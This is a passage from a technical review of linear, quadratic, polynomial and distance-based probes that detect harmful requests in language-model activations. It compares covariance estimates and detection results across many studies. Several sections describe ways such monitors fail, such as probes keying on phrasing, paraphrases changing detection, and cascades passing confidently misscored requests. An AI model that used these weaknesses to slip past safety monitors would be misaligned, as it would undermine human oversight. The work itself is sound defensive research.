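F = ‖Σ₁ − Σ₂‖ / (½(‖Σ₁‖ + ‖Σ₂‖))

where ‖Σ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. F is zero for identical matrices. To see how large F would be by chance, they shuffled the class labels 1,000 times and recomputed it. The p-value in the table is the share of shuffles that gave at least the observed value.

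| Classes compared | GPT-OSS-20B | BERT-large |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science and Shakespeare | 1.24 (p < 0.001) | 1.27 (p < 0.001) |
| Information security and theory of computation | 1.27 (p < 0.001) | 1.20 (p < 0.001) |
| Hateful and other tweets | 0.42 (p = 0.025) | 0.49 (p = 0.13) |

The covariance of activations differed about a third as much between hateful and other tweets, all about the 2020 US election, as between two academic subjects, so a change of topic altered it more than a change from acceptable to hateful content. Adding an instruction to classify hate speech before each tweet slightly reduced the difference between hateful and other tweets, which was then not significant at the 5% level in either model.

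The study has the advantage of drawing both classes from a single source, but it is small. It estimated 1,275 distinct covariance entries for each class from only 100 sentences, so F would be well above zero even for identical classes. The study also reports that covariance accounts for 93–94% of the estimated Gaussian divergence between the hateful and other tweets. Two random samples of this size from a single Gaussian population would give about 96%, so that figure is not evidence of a real difference. Many of the tweets labeled hateful are ordinary political abuse, and none is a request to a model for help with anything dangerous. The results might not apply to a monitor that reads a middle layer to detect harmful requests.

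*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) compares the directions that carry most of the activations' energy, using 5,000 prompts from each of three datasets: mathematics problems and two harmful datasets, BeaverTails and ToxiGen, the latter a collection of toxic statements. The harmful prompts and the mathematics problems shared these directions more than chance would predict. In some cases, a harmful dataset overlapped more with the mathematics problems than with the other harmful dataset. This is evidence against harmful text having one characteristic shape of spread. However, two classes can share the same directions and still differ in how much they vary along each.

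Chen, Kur and colleagues (2026), in *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection*, found that unsafe inputs were concentrated in a small part of the space that safe inputs occupy. They extracted features with a sparse autoencoder (a network that rewrites activations as combinations of a few features) and used them to divide safe data into 50 to 200 clusters. In each of six models, half of the unsafe points fell in 2 to 9 clusters. But when they added two benign datasets that the detector had not seen, half of those points fell in just 1 to 3 clusters. The concentration may therefore come from comparing a few narrow datasets with a broad safe collection of about 206,000 examples. The features also came from the last token of the model's response, so the clusters reflect what the model wrote as well as what the user asked.

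### A theory that assumes unequal variances

In *High-Dimensional Random Projection for Activation Steering in Language Models*, Pham, Abdullaev and colleagues (2026) model an activation as a sum of many features plus noise. Each feature has its own direction, and its strength is Gaussian with a mean and variance that depend on the class, so the model allows classes to differ in spread. A difference of means picks up only the differences in average strength.

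Their remedy is to multiply the activation by a random matrix and apply a function that combines each resulting number with its absolute value. Because the average absolute value of a variable depends on its spread as well as its mean, a difference in variance becomes a difference in means in the new space, which a linear method can use.

The paper proves a lower bound on this extra signal. The bound is positive only when

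|Δ| > √2·‖r‖/κ

where Δ is the sum of the variance differences over all features, r is the difference between the class means, and κ is a constant. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the means are close together. Because Δ adds up signed differences, it can also be zero when some features vary more in harmful text and others vary more in benign text, even though a quadratic monitor could use both.

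Pham and colleagues assume the variances are unequal and do not measure them. They test the method on steering, which means adding a vector to the activations to change a model's behaviour. It usually worked better than ordinary steering, but this does not show how much the variance of activations differs between harmful and harmless prompts.

### Harm categories and benign topics

Any class that mixes several topics has two sources of spread:

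covariance of the class = average covariance within topics + covariance of the topic means

Suppose requests within each topic have a variance of 1 along some direction, and the means of the benign topics have a variance of 1.3 along it. A benign set that covers all these topics then has a variance of 2.3, while a harmful set confined to one topic has a variance of 1. This ratio of 2.3 matches the Pythia result, even though harmful and benign requests are equally spread within any single topic. Adding more kinds of harm to the harmful set could shrink or reverse the gap.

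Different kinds of harmful requests have different mean activations. Maruyama and Pace computed a direction from the safe mean to the mean of each of their seven categories. The directions for drugs and weapons, financial crime, non-violent crime and violence were close together. The direction for privacy violations was farthest from the others, with hate speech and discrimination in between. Part of this pattern was present before any training, so it must come partly from the words and structure of the prompts.

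These differences can spread out the scores a monitor gives to harmful requests. By the end of training, the seven directions had similar lengths but were at different angles to the general harm direction. A probe that uses the general direction would therefore give privacy violations a lower average score than violence. At a strict threshold, it would tend to miss privacy violations first, even if each category had the same spread as benign requests.

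In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) found much less variety among directions. They trained a separate linear probe for each of 55 kinds of harm in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. In every layer but one, a single dimension accounted for 95% of the combined squared length of the probes' weight vectors. Yet after the researchers removed each probe's direction from the activations, a newly trained probe could still separate the classes with high accuracy.

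Their probes were trained on only 10 harmful prompts per category, and all of them used Alpaca for the benign class, which tends to make the directions similar. Llorente-Saguer's follow-up used 100 prompts per class and got a different result. Removing the harm direction lowered AUROC, with the maximum taken over tokens, to an average of about 0.60 in four instruction-tuned models. In any case, similar directions do not imply a tight harmful class, because a probe's weights do not measure how far individual requests scatter around their mean.

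*HarmProfile* (2026) describes a plot in which hate, privacy and sexual content form tight clusters, while fraud and illicit activity are more dispersed. But the plot shows embeddings of model-written text, not activations, and it was made with t-SNE, which distorts distances and densities. In Olmo's activations, by contrast, hate speech was slightly more spread out than the other categories.

### Prompt length and the monitor's own direction

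Longer prompts scatter less after mean pooling, by an amount that depends on how correlated their tokens are. Suppose each token's activation has variance σ² along some direction, and any two tokens in the same prompt have correlation ρ. The average over n tokens then has variance

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

The Pythia code averaged activations over all tokens, so prompt length could account for at least part of the gap. If tokens were independent, harmful prompts 2.3 times as long as benign ones would be enough to explain the Pythia ratio. If the correlation between tokens were 0.05, harmful prompts would need about 73 tokens when benign ones had 10. Using only the last token avoids this averaging but, as with AdvBench, makes the result sensitive to how the prompts end.

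Even a gap that survives these checks may have little effect on a linear monitor. Total variance is the sum of the variance along thousands of directions, and a few of them can dominate it. Llorente-Saguer's follow-up found that the harm direction lay at an average angle of about 82° to the main axis of benign variance, so only about 2% of the variance along that axis contributes to the variance along the harm direction. Benign requests could therefore spread out much more along their main axis without noticeably moving the monitor's threshold.

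Detection rates give some indirect evidence about spread along a probe's direction. Llorente-Saguer's best linear probe had a mean AUROC of 0.982 and caught 79.7% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-positive rate. The earlier Gaussian example had almost the same AUROC, and its detection rate was 75% with equal spread and 84% with a wider harmful class. The observed rate falls between the two, which suggests roughly equal spread or a somewhat wider harmful class, the opposite of what Llorente-Saguer's angle measurements suggested. This is only a rough check, because the figures are averages over 12 models and the test set mixes several sources whose scores may not be Gaussian.

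### What probes learn from phrasing

Spread along the monitor's direction also depends on what that direction represents. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) tested whether probes detect harm or merely the style of harmful datasets. They trained classifiers on the last token's final-layer activation in models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Accuracy was above 98% when training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A simple classifier that used only counts of words and short phrases usually exceeded 95%.

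They then trained probes on Alpaca and one harmful dataset and tested them on other harmful datasets. The probes detected 0% to 31% of the harmful requests in HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% of those in AdvBench.

In another experiment, GPT-4o replaced the harmful content of each test prompt with something innocent but kept the sentence structure, so a request to make a bomb became a request to make bread. A probe that detected harm would classify these cleaned prompts as benign. GPT-4o then paraphrased the cleaned prompts to change their structure too. The table gives the accuracy of probes trained on AdvBench and Alpaca.

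| Model | Original test data | Cleaned prompts | Cleaned and paraphrased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |

The probes flagged about three quarters of the benign prompts that kept the structure of AdvBench prompts, but far fewer of those with a different structure. They also flagged 40–80% of the benign prompts in XSTest, which use alarming words in harmless questions such as "How do I kill a Python process?"

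Wang and colleagues report accuracies, not variances, but their results still bear on spread. If a probe's direction partly measures phrasing, harmful prompts that share a template will get similar scores, and the harmful class will appear to have little spread. Real misuse comes in many phrasings, so its scores would vary more. The failure on HarmBench is a shift in the mean, because the scores for a whole dataset fell below the threshold. But when a monitor is used on requests of both styles, they form a single harmful class whose spread includes the distance between the two means.

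Trigger words can stretch the upper tail of the benign class in the same way. If one benign request in a hundred resembles an XSTest prompt and the monitor flags 40–80% of these, they alone would produce a false-positive rate of 0.4–0.8%, several times a strict limit of 0.1%. The developer would have to raise the threshold and would then miss more harmful requests. An ordinary benign test set such as Alpaca may contain too few of these prompts to show the problem.

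Maruyama and Pace found that wording affects probes even in an untrained model. Their probes reached an AUROC of about 0.9 on a randomly initialised Olmo, which cannot have learned any concept of harm. When a language model rewrote the test prompts in different vocabulary, AUROC at early checkpoints fell to between 0.6 and 0.8 for some categories. It stayed near the maximum for violence and privacy, probably because some cues in the text survived the rewriting. If wording can separate the means of harmful and benign activations in an untrained model, it can also make their spreads differ.

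### What a sound measurement would need

Isolating the effect of harm on spread requires harmful and benign requests that match in everything else. One approach is to write pairs that differ by a few words, like those *Why Do Large Language Models Generate Harmful Content?* (2026) uses to trace the causes of harmful output. The pairs should span many topics and phrasings, since a single template would artificially reduce the spread of both classes. Two benign datasets from different sources would provide a baseline. If they differ in spread from each other as much as the harmful class differs from either, harm is not the likely cause. Repeating the measurement on an untrained copy of the model would show how much of the gap in spread comes from the text alone.

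Matched pairs show whether harm itself changes the spread, but a developer also needs to know the spread in deployment, where harmful and benign requests also differ in topic and length. Measuring that requires a sample of real benign traffic and harmful requests from several independent sources, using the same layer and pooling as the monitor. The researcher should fit the monitor's direction on one set of requests and measure the two variances, wᵀΣ₀w and wᵀΣ₁w, on another, because when there are more dimensions than examples, a probe's scores can cluster tightly on its training requests but not on new ones. The researcher should also measure the upper percentiles of the benign scores, in case their distribution has heavy tails.

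If scores along one fixed direction are Gaussian, 100 requests per class are enough to detect a variance ratio of 2.3, because the 95% margin of error on the ratio is roughly a factor of 1.5. Distinguishing a ratio of 1.1 from equality would take about 1,700 requests per class.

Measuring the whole covariance matrix takes far more data. Suppose the two classes had the same covariance in 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher knew the benign matrix exactly but estimated the harmful one from 10,000 requests. Every true variance ratio would be 1, but the estimated ratios would range from about 0.13 to 2.7 depending on the direction. The researcher therefore has to choose directions on one sample and confirm their ratios on another, or compare the results with those from shuffled labels, as Ponde and colleagues did.

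## Do quadratic and other nonlinear monitors catch more in practice?

In published tests on harmful requests, nonlinear monitors have done slightly better than linear ones, typically by about one percentage point. A quadratic monitor can use differences in spread that a linear one ignores, but it has to learn thousands of times as many parameters from the same examples. Errors in those parameters can outweigh the benefit of using the differences in spread. The reported gains also have several possible causes besides unequal spread.

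### The cost of a covariance matrix for each class

QDA needs a covariance matrix for each class. For activations of 4,096 values, the two matrices have about 16.8 million free parameters (2 × 8,390,656), and the main difficulty is estimating them accurately. Scoring one activation takes about 34 million multiplications, less than 1% of the computation a separate classifier built on Gemma 3 4B uses on a single token.

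QDA uses the inverse of each matrix, which magnifies some of the errors. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction, and a developer estimates the covariance matrix from n examples in d dimensions. Bhandari, M R and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs*, give the range that the estimated variances would cover:

from (1 − √(d/n))² to (1 + √(d/n))²

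With 4,096 dimensions and 10,000 examples, this formula gives the earlier range of 0.13 to 2.7. Inverting the two extremes gives weights of 7.7 and 0.37, although every weight should be 1. The largest weights go to the directions whose variance the sample happened to underestimate most.

LDA also inverts a covariance matrix, but estimation error lowers its AUROC much less. The table shows the AUROC each method would reach on two Gaussian classes in 4,096 dimensions, with the same covariance matrix and means three standard deviations apart. With perfect estimates, both methods would reach 0.983.

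| Training examples per class | LDA | QDA |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.96 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.98 | 0.89 |

LDA only has to find one good direction, so its loss depends on d/n, the number of dimensions divided by the number of examples. QDA adds up an error from every pair of dimensions, and the total has a variance of roughly d²/n once n is much larger than d. LDA therefore needs n to be much larger than d, while QDA needs n to be much larger than d², which is about 17 million here.

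At these sample sizes, QDA performs poorly even when the classes really do differ in spread. As calculated earlier, a 10% difference in variance across about 2,000 directions could separate the classes with an AUROC of 0.983. If a developer estimated both full covariance matrices from 10,000 examples per class, QDA would reach an AUROC of only about 0.55 on the same data.

Unequal class sizes are another problem, because developers often have fewer harmful examples than benign ones. Bejaoui, Elkhalil and colleagues (2020), in *Improved Design of Quadratic Discriminant Analysis Classifier in Imbalanced Settings*, simulated two classes with identical covariance in 1,000 dimensions, with 500 training examples in one class and 1,000 in the other. Even with regularisation, QDA assigned every test point to the same class. Its score is the difference between two distances, and the distance based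 on fewer examples has more estimation error, so the errors no longer cancel. When the true covariances are similar, the remaining error is mostly a constant added to every score.

A developer who sets the monitor's threshold from real benign scores would compensate for that constant. But the random part of the error would remain, and in the simulation the two classes' scores overlapped heavily. Bejaoui and colleagues' remedy is to set the amount of regularisation separately for each class and correct the constant.

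### Simpler covariance estimates

A developer can reduce the error by estimating fewer parameters. The table gives the number per class for activations of 4,096 values.

| Covariance model | Free parameters per class |
|---|---|
| Full matrix | 8,390,656 |
| 64 main directions, plus one variance for all the others | about 260,000 |
| Diagonal (a variance for each value, no correlations) | 4,096 |
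| One variance for all directions | 1 |

A diagonal covariance matrix is easy to estimate and invert, but it discards the correlations that let LDA cancel noise. Bhandari and colleagues compared full and diagonal matrices on linear probes that predict whether a model's answers are correct. AUROC on validation data ranged from 0.61 to 0.77 with the full matrix, depending on the model and layer, and from 0.52 to 0.65 with the diagonal one.

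A low-rank model keeps correlations in a limited number of directions. If the developer keeps 64 directions and discards the others altogether, each class has only 2,080 covariance parameters. With 10,000 examples per class, the error term in QDA's score would have a variance of about 0.4, much smaller than the score's own variance of 9 in the example above.

The chosen directions may miss the signal. Activations vary most with things like topic and style, and Llorente-Saguer found the harm direction almost at right angles to the main axis of benign variance. Bhandari and colleagues retrained a nonlinear probe on only the 64 strongest of 2,304 directions. It kept 85% of its above-chance AUROC on new questions from the training dataset, but only 56% on PopQA, a dataset of questions about obscure people and things.

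Shrinkage keeps the full matrix but pulls it towards a simpler target. If the developer averages the estimate equally with the identity matrix, the variances of 0.13 and 2.7 become 0.56 and 1.85, and the largest weight after inversion drops from 7.7 to 1.8. The Ledoit–Wolf method chooses the amount of shrinkage from the data by the formula

α = min(β, δ)/δ

where δ measures how far the estimate lies from the target and β estimates how much of that distance is sampling noise. With few examples, most of the distance is noise and α is close to 1. With many examples, α approaches 0.

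The statistician Jerome Friedman's regularised discriminant analysis, from 1989, shrinks in two steps. In slightly simplified form, the first step pulls each class's matrix towards the pooled one, and the second pulls the result towards equal, uncorrelated variances:

Σₖ(λ) = (1 − λ)Σₖ + λΣ

Σₖ(λ, γ) = (1 − γ)Σₖ(λ) + γvₖI

Here Σ is the pooled matrix and vₖ is the average variance in Σₖ(λ). With γ = 0, λ = 0 gives QDA, λ = 1 gives LDA, and values in between give a boundary that curves less than QDA's. With λ = 1 and γ = 1, the rule reduces to the difference of means. With λ = 0 and γ = 1, each class keeps only its average variance, which would still separate the classes in the earlier example of 50 directions with equal means. The developer picks λ and γ by testing combinations on held-out data.

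Shrinkage can work well with very little data. In *Exact Degeneracy Under Balanced k-Shot Sampling*, Qu (2026) classified ordinary texts, such as banking queries and news stories, from a few labeled examples per class. The strongest evidence for shrinkage came from E5-Mistral, a language model adapted to produce one 4,096-value vector per text, where shrinkage LDA beat both a tuned linear probe and a rule that picks the nearest class mean in all 16 settings. Its advantage depended on the embedding model, not on the number of dimensions, and shrank with more examples. These results are for a covariance matrix shared by every class. Qu avoided shrinking a separate matrix for each class because that method breaks down with two examples per class.

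### How a truncated polynomial classifier works

A developer can also learn a quadratic term without estimating any covariance matrix. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, did this with truncated polynomial classifiers, which start from a linear probe and add terms of increasing degree:

s(x) = b + wᵀx + xᵀWx + …

The matrix W holds a weight for each pair of activation values. Activations in Gemma 3 27B have 5,376 values, so W would contain about 29 million weights. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build the quadratic term from R = 64 directions:

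xᵀWx = c₁(u₁ᵀx)² + c₂(u₂ᵀx)² + … + c₆₄(u₆₄ᵀx)²

This reduces the term to 344,128 parameters. Each u is a direction, and each c is a positive or negative coefficient. A positive coefficient raises the score of requests that lie far from zero on either side along u, whereas a negative one lowers it. Positive coefficients are therefore useful for directions in which harmful requests spread more widely than benign ones, and negative coefficients for directions in which benign requests spread more widely.

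The QDA score takes the same form after a change of coordinates, but QDA derives its directions and coefficients from the two covariance matrices. The polynomial classifier learns them by reducing its errors on labeled requests, so it does not need to model variation irrelevant to harm. The higher terms use cubes, fourth powers and fifth powers instead of squares, and each term has its own 64 directions.

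The developer trains the monitor one term at a time, starting with an ordinary logistic regression probe and freezing its weights. The developer then trains the quadratic term to reduce the classification loss of the combined score, freezes it, and repeats the process for the cubic and higher terms. The first stage therefore remains exactly the original linear probe, and each longer version is a usable classifier. When Oldfield and colleagues instead trained all five terms together, the versions with fewer terms did not work reliably.

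This structure lets the monitor stop early. It calculates the linear score, converts it into a probability of harm, and stops if the probability is below a limit τ or above 1 − τ. Otherwise it adds the quadratic term and checks again. With τ = 0.1, for example, only requests with a probability between 10% and 90% would continue. With suitable limits, stopping early often performed as well as applying all five terms to every request, and it used only slightly more parameters per request than the linear probe.

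As in other cascades, a harmful request that the linear probe confidently scores as benign never reaches the later terms.

### Gains on WildGuardMix

Oldfield and colleagues trained their classifiers on WildGuardMix, a collection of harmful and harmless prompts, many of them adversarial, with about 86,800 training prompts and 1,700 test prompts. They averaged activations over all tokens of each prompt. They included in the comparison an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small neural network that passes weighted sums through a nonlinear function. The MLP had about as many parameters as the full polynomial.

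The table gives F1 on the test prompts, in percent. F1 is the harmonic mean of the detection rate and the share of flags that are correct. The "quadratic only" probe, which the paper calls bilinear, has no linear term.

| Probe | Gemma 3 27B | Qwen3 30B | GPT-OSS 20B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 88.0 | 85.5 | 86.7 | 83.2 |
| Quadratic only | 88.8 | 84.9 | 87.1 | 84.8 |
| MLP | 88.5 | 85.5 | 87.9 | 83.8 |
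| Polynomial, five terms | 88.9 | 85.6 | 88.1 | 84.5 |

The polynomial probe beat the linear probe by 0.8, 0.04, 1.4 and 1.2 points, and it beat the MLP by less than a point on every model. With 1,700 test prompts, each F1 score has a standard error of roughly one point. Comparing probes on the same prompts reduces the uncertainty, but a difference of a few tenths of a point is still weak evidence that one probe is better.

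The choice of layer mattered at least as much as the choice between a linear and a polynomial probe. In the main comparison, Oldfield and colleagues chose between layers 16 and 20 for Llama 3.2 3B. In a wider search, the linear probe scored 84.6 at layer 12, slightly more than the polynomial scored at layer 16. At layer 12, the polynomial beat the linear probe by less than 0.2 points.

Moving from validation prompts to test prompts had an even larger effect. All the probes scored between 95% and 98.5% on the validation prompts, which were held out from the training collection, and about ten points or more lower on the test prompts. On Qwen3 30B, the polynomial probe led by 1.9 points in validation but by almost nothing on the test set, evidently because its extra terms had fitted patterns that did not carry over.

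The gains were larger for some types of harm. On Gemma 3 27B, the full polynomial was almost 10 percentage points more accurate than the linear probe on prompts about individuals' private information and on prompts about stereotypes and discrimination. In Olmo's activations, privacy violations were also the category whose mean lay in the most unusual direction. A single linear direction may fit such categories poorly because their means shift in different directions, not because of unequal spread.

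The most encouraging result comes from ToxicChat, a set of about 5,000 prompts that real users sent to a chatbot. Without retraining, the linear probe caught 78.7% of the toxic prompts and flagged 12.5% of the harmless ones, while the polynomial caught 82.2% and flagged 8.0%. Some of the false alarms were prompts that ToxicChat labels as harmless but the classifiers' training data would count as harmful. Even so, a false-positive rate of 8% is far too high for monitoring live traffic without a second stage.

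### Other reasons a quadratic term can help

A learned quadratic term can respond to unequal spread, but also to other patterns, such as an interaction between two features. Suppose each feature is either +1 or −1, with both values equally common in each class, and a request is harmful when the two features differ. Each feature then has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 in both classes. No weighted sum can separate the classes, but the product x₁x₂ separates them perfectly. The classes are equally scattered overall, but their covariance matrices differ because the features have a correlation of +1 in benign requests and −1 in harmful ones.

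A quadratic term can help even when both classes have the same variance. For example, a linear monitor might score 80% of benign requests at −0.5 and the other 20%, harmless questions with alarming words, at 2. It might score 80% of harmful requests at 1.5 and the other 20% at −1. Both classes then have a variance of 1. Any cut-off low enough to catch the harmful requests at 1.5 also flags the 20% of benign requests at 2. A quadratic rule can flag only scores near 1.5, catching the same 80% of harmful requests with no false alarms.

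Squared terms also respond to differences between class means. The average of (uᵀx)² within a class is the variance along u plus the square of the mean along u, so a class can have a high average because its mean is far from zero. This could explain why the quadratic-only probe did about as well as the linear one on WildGuardMix.

The learned weights don't show which of these patterns is responsible. Oldfield and colleagues examined a request for instructions to make a nuclear bomb. After the quadratic term was added, the classifier scored the request at 18.11, far above the cut-off of 0, but the most influential pairs of activation values each raised the score by only about 0.005. There are more than 14 million possible pairs, and the evidence is divided among too many of them for a person to tell whether the quadratic term is detecting a few interactions or a difference in spread. The full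 polynomial also contains third to fifth powers, so its lead over the linear probe might not come from the quadratic term at all.

### MLP probes for harmful requests

Other studies of MLP probes are less informative about whether nonlinearity helps. Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Interface*, trained a six-layer MLP with 12.6 million parameters on the last token's activation in Llama 3.1 8B. The probe reached an F1 of 99.1% on plainly worded prompts from WildJailbreak, 82.7% on BeaverTails and 83.5% on AEGIS 2.0, another safety dataset. The study has no linear baseline, so a linear probe might have done equally well. The high score on WildJailbreak is particularly weak evidence, since word and phrase counts alone did nearly as well as probes in similar tests by Wang and colleagues.

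In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) trained linear, MLP and transformer probes to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. All three were mostly weak on attack types missing from their training data.

### Conflicting evidence from hallucination and factual correctness

Two studies of detection tasks that don't involve harmful requests looked more closely at whether nonlinear probes add anything once the covariance estimate is good enough. They reached opposite conclusions.

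In *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, Lee, Seo and Lim (2026) tested probes on three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using three datasets that pair factual answers with hallucinated ones. Projecting activations onto the difference of means gave an average AUROC of 0.834. Shrinkage LDA raised this to 0.920, and logistic regression with a strong L2 penalty reached 0.952. Shrinkage LDA, which has a linear boundary, thus closed about 73% of the gap between the simplest probe and the best one. None of twelve more elaborate designs improved on the penalised logistic regression.

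Regularisation made a large difference in these tests. Logistic regression scored 0.952 with a penalty and only 0.928 without one. Rescaling the activations so that every direction had the same variance reduced the penalised version's score to 0.790, because it magnified noise in directions with little variance. A developer who compared an MLP with a poorly regularised linear probe could easily mistake the resulting gap in scores for a benefit of nonlinearity.

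Lee and colleagues also removed the difference-of-means direction from the activations, and AUROC fell to 0.499. They conclude that the signal depends on the mean shift. But they used logistic regression, which cannot detect differences in spread and would also score 0.5 in the earlier example of 50 directions with equal means. The result therefore shows that linear probes need a mean shift, but not whether the classes also differ in spread.

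Their test of an MLP is more informative, because an MLP can respond to differences in spread. On the full activations, its AUROC was within 0.002 of penalised logistic regression's for every model and dataset. This suggests there was little usable difference in spread. However, each activation had roughly 4,000 values and the datasets had only about 4,000 to 20,000 examples, which may be too few to learn a small difference across thousands of directions.

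Bhandari and colleagues had far more data. They sampled up to 32 answers per question from three models with 2 to 3 billion parameters. This gave them 643,000 to 1.22 million training examples per layer, or about 280 to 600 per dimension. Even with this much data, MLPs clearly beat LDA on new questions from the same dataset, TriviaQA.

| Model | LDA AUROC | MLP AUROC | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
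| Gemma 2 2B | 0.711 | 0.759 | 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.610 | 0.687 | 0.08 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.632 | 0.732 | 0.10 |

A poor covariance estimate cannot explain these gaps. The Ledoit–Wolf formula gave almost no shrinkage, and tuning the amount by hand changed AUROC by at most 0.01. But LDA did considerably worse with only 20,000 examples, and moving to the full dataset closed 41% of its gap to the MLP on Llama and 25% on Qwen. Estimation error therefore accounts for some of the MLP's apparent advantage, and the rest remains with ample data.

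The remaining advantage may come from how Bhandari and colleagues defined the labels. They added the word "True" or "False" after each answer and trained the probe to recognise whether that word was right. One class contains correct answers followed by "True" and wrong answers followed by "False", and the second class contains the other two combinations. They did this so that the probe could not succeed by relying on superficial features of the answer, such as its length.

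The design has the same structure as the example with two features. If activations recorded the answer's correctness and the added word as separate linear features, the two classes would have equal means and opposite correlations between the features. A linear probe could then succeed only if the language model had already combined the features. The labels may therefore have favored nonlinear probes, and the study doesn't establish whether its MLPs combine the features themselves. A harmful-request monitor doesn't use such labels, but harm could still depend on interactions between features.

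The nonlinear advantage was also less reliable on new datasets. Without retraining, the MLP had the highest AUROC in five of six tests. In the sixth, Qwen2.5 on PopQA, it scored 0.573, below the plain difference of means at 0.672.

Harmful-request monitors probably fall between these two studies in the number of training prompts per dimension. Oldfield and colleagues had about 13 for Gemma 3 27B using WildGuardMix, compared with one to five for Lee and colleagues and hundreds for Bhandari and colleagues. Thirteen is enough for a well-regularised linear probe and for a quadratic term limited to 64 directions, but far too few for full QDA.

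### Nonlinear bias probes with 300 examples

On very small datasets, more flexible probes can perform worse than linear ones. Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, trained probes to detect references to gender, race, religion and age in the activations of six models. They compared linear probes with MLPs and with support vector machines that allow curved boundaries, using 300 examples in each of 72 settings.

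The support vector machine's AUROC was typically 0.068 below the linear probe's, and the MLP's was 0.015 below. The MLP beat the linear probe by more than 0.005 in only 4 settings, and the support vector machine did so in none. The linear probe detected a signal in 69 of the 72 settings, compared with 53 for the MLP and 46 for the support vector machine.

The experiment gave nonlinear probes little room to outperform linear ones. In a third of the settings, every text contained a demographic marker and linear probes already had an AUROC of about 1. In the others, 70% or 90% of the texts contained no marker, and no probe could classify those texts better than chance. Hai and Li also prove an upper limit on AUROC that applies to nonlinear probes, but the proof assumes that both classes have the same covariance matrix, so it does not rule out gains when the spreads are unequal. Still, with a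 few hundred labeled examples, a nonlinear probe is likely to lose more to estimation error than it gains.

### No direct test of LDA against QDA

None of these studies compares LDA with QDA on the same harmful and benign requests. The comparison on WildGuardMix comes closest, but its linear baseline is logistic regression and its quadratic terms do not come from class covariances. It also reports F1 at a 50% probability threshold, not detection rates at 1% or 0.1% false positives, where differences in spread matter most. A one-point gain in F1 could therefore accompany either a large improvement or no improvement at a strict threshold.

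Full QDA would be a poor choice for a direct test because it estimates a separate covariance matrix for each class. With 4,096-dimensional activations, each matrix has nearly two hundred times as many entries as WildGuardMix has training prompts (about 87,000). Friedman's regularised version would be a fairer comparison with LDA because it uses separate covariance matrices only as far as held-out data support them.

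## Does distance from benign traffic detect harmful requests better?

Harmful requests are much rarer than benign ones, so a monitor that learns only from benign traffic would be convenient. Such a monitor measures how far a request's activation lies from typical benign activations and flags the most distant requests. In the broadest comparison so far, this approach caught far fewer unsafe cases than a supervised linear probe. Detectors that also measure the distance to known harmful examples do much better, but there is little evidence that giving each class its own covariance matrix explains the improvement.

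### Mahalanobis distance

The usual measure is Mahalanobis distance. For an activation x, the distance from the benign mean is

D₀(x) = √((x − μ₀)ᵀΣ₀⁻¹(x − μ₀))

With a single activation value, this distance is the number of standard deviations between x and the mean. With several values, the inverse covariance matrix scales each direction by the benign spread along it and accounts for correlations between the values. Hua, Li and colleagues note in *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2026) that researchers have used the measure for out-of-distribution (OOD) detection in neural networks since at least 2018.

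In the two-dimensional example from the first section, benign activations have mean (0, 0), variances of 4 and 1, and a covariance of 1.6. The points (2, 1) and (2, −1) are both 2.24 from the mean in ordinary distance, but their Mahalanobis distances are 1.05 and 3.16. The second point is more unusual because the two coordinates of benign activations usually rise and fall together. If benign activations are Gaussian, 57% of them have a larger Mahalanobis distance than the first point, and only 0.7% have a larger one than the second. A monitor that uses this distance with a 1% false-positive rate would therefore flag the second point but not the first.

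### Three detectors that share the name

"Mahalanobis detector" can mean three things. The first, D₁, is the distance from the harmful mean, computed with either the harmful covariance matrix or a shared one.

| Score | Covariance | Needs harmful examples | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| D₀ | benign only | no | ellipsoid around the benign mean |
| D₀² − D₁² | one shared matrix | yes | flat, the same as LDA |
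| D₀² − D₁² | one matrix per class | yes | curved, the same as QDA apart from a constant |

With a shared matrix Σ, the quadratic terms cancel as before:

D₀² − D₁² = 2(μ₁ − μ₀)ᵀΣ⁻¹x + constant

This is the LDA score multiplied by 2, so the second detector is a linear monitor under another name. With separate matrices, the quadratic terms remain:

D₀² − D₁² = 2L(x) − log(|Σ₀|/|Σ₁|)

Here L(x) is the best score for Gaussian classes, so the third detector is QDA without its determinant term. That term is the same for every request, so leaving it out changes nothing if the developer sets the threshold from benign scores. The omission matters if the developer assigns each request to the nearer class, or if a class consists of several clusters, each with its own determinant.

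Some detectors subtract the distances without squaring them. The two versions are related by

D₀ − D₁ = (D₀² − D₁²)/(D₀ + D₁)

The two versions always agree on which class is nearer, but they can rank requests differently because the denominator varies from request to request. With a shared covariance matrix, the unsquared version therefore has a flat boundary only at a threshold of zero. For Gaussian activations with thousands of values, the denominator hardly varies, so they give almost the same ranking.

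### What benign-only distance loses in high dimensions

A benign-only detector ignores the direction in which a request differs from the benign mean. In the two-dimensional example, LDA reaches an AUROC of 0.88 and catches 25% of harmful requests at a 1% false-positive rate. Benign-only distance reaches 0.75 and catches 13%, because benign requests on the far side of the mean score as high as harmful ones.

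The loss grows with the number of dimensions. After scaling, each dimension adds 1 on average to a benign request's squared distance from the mean. Over d dimensions, the squared distance averages d, with a standard deviation of √(2d) for Gaussian data, so the typical distance is about √d. With 4,096 dimensions, the distance is typically about 64, with a standard deviation of about 0.7, so almost no benign requests are close to the mean.

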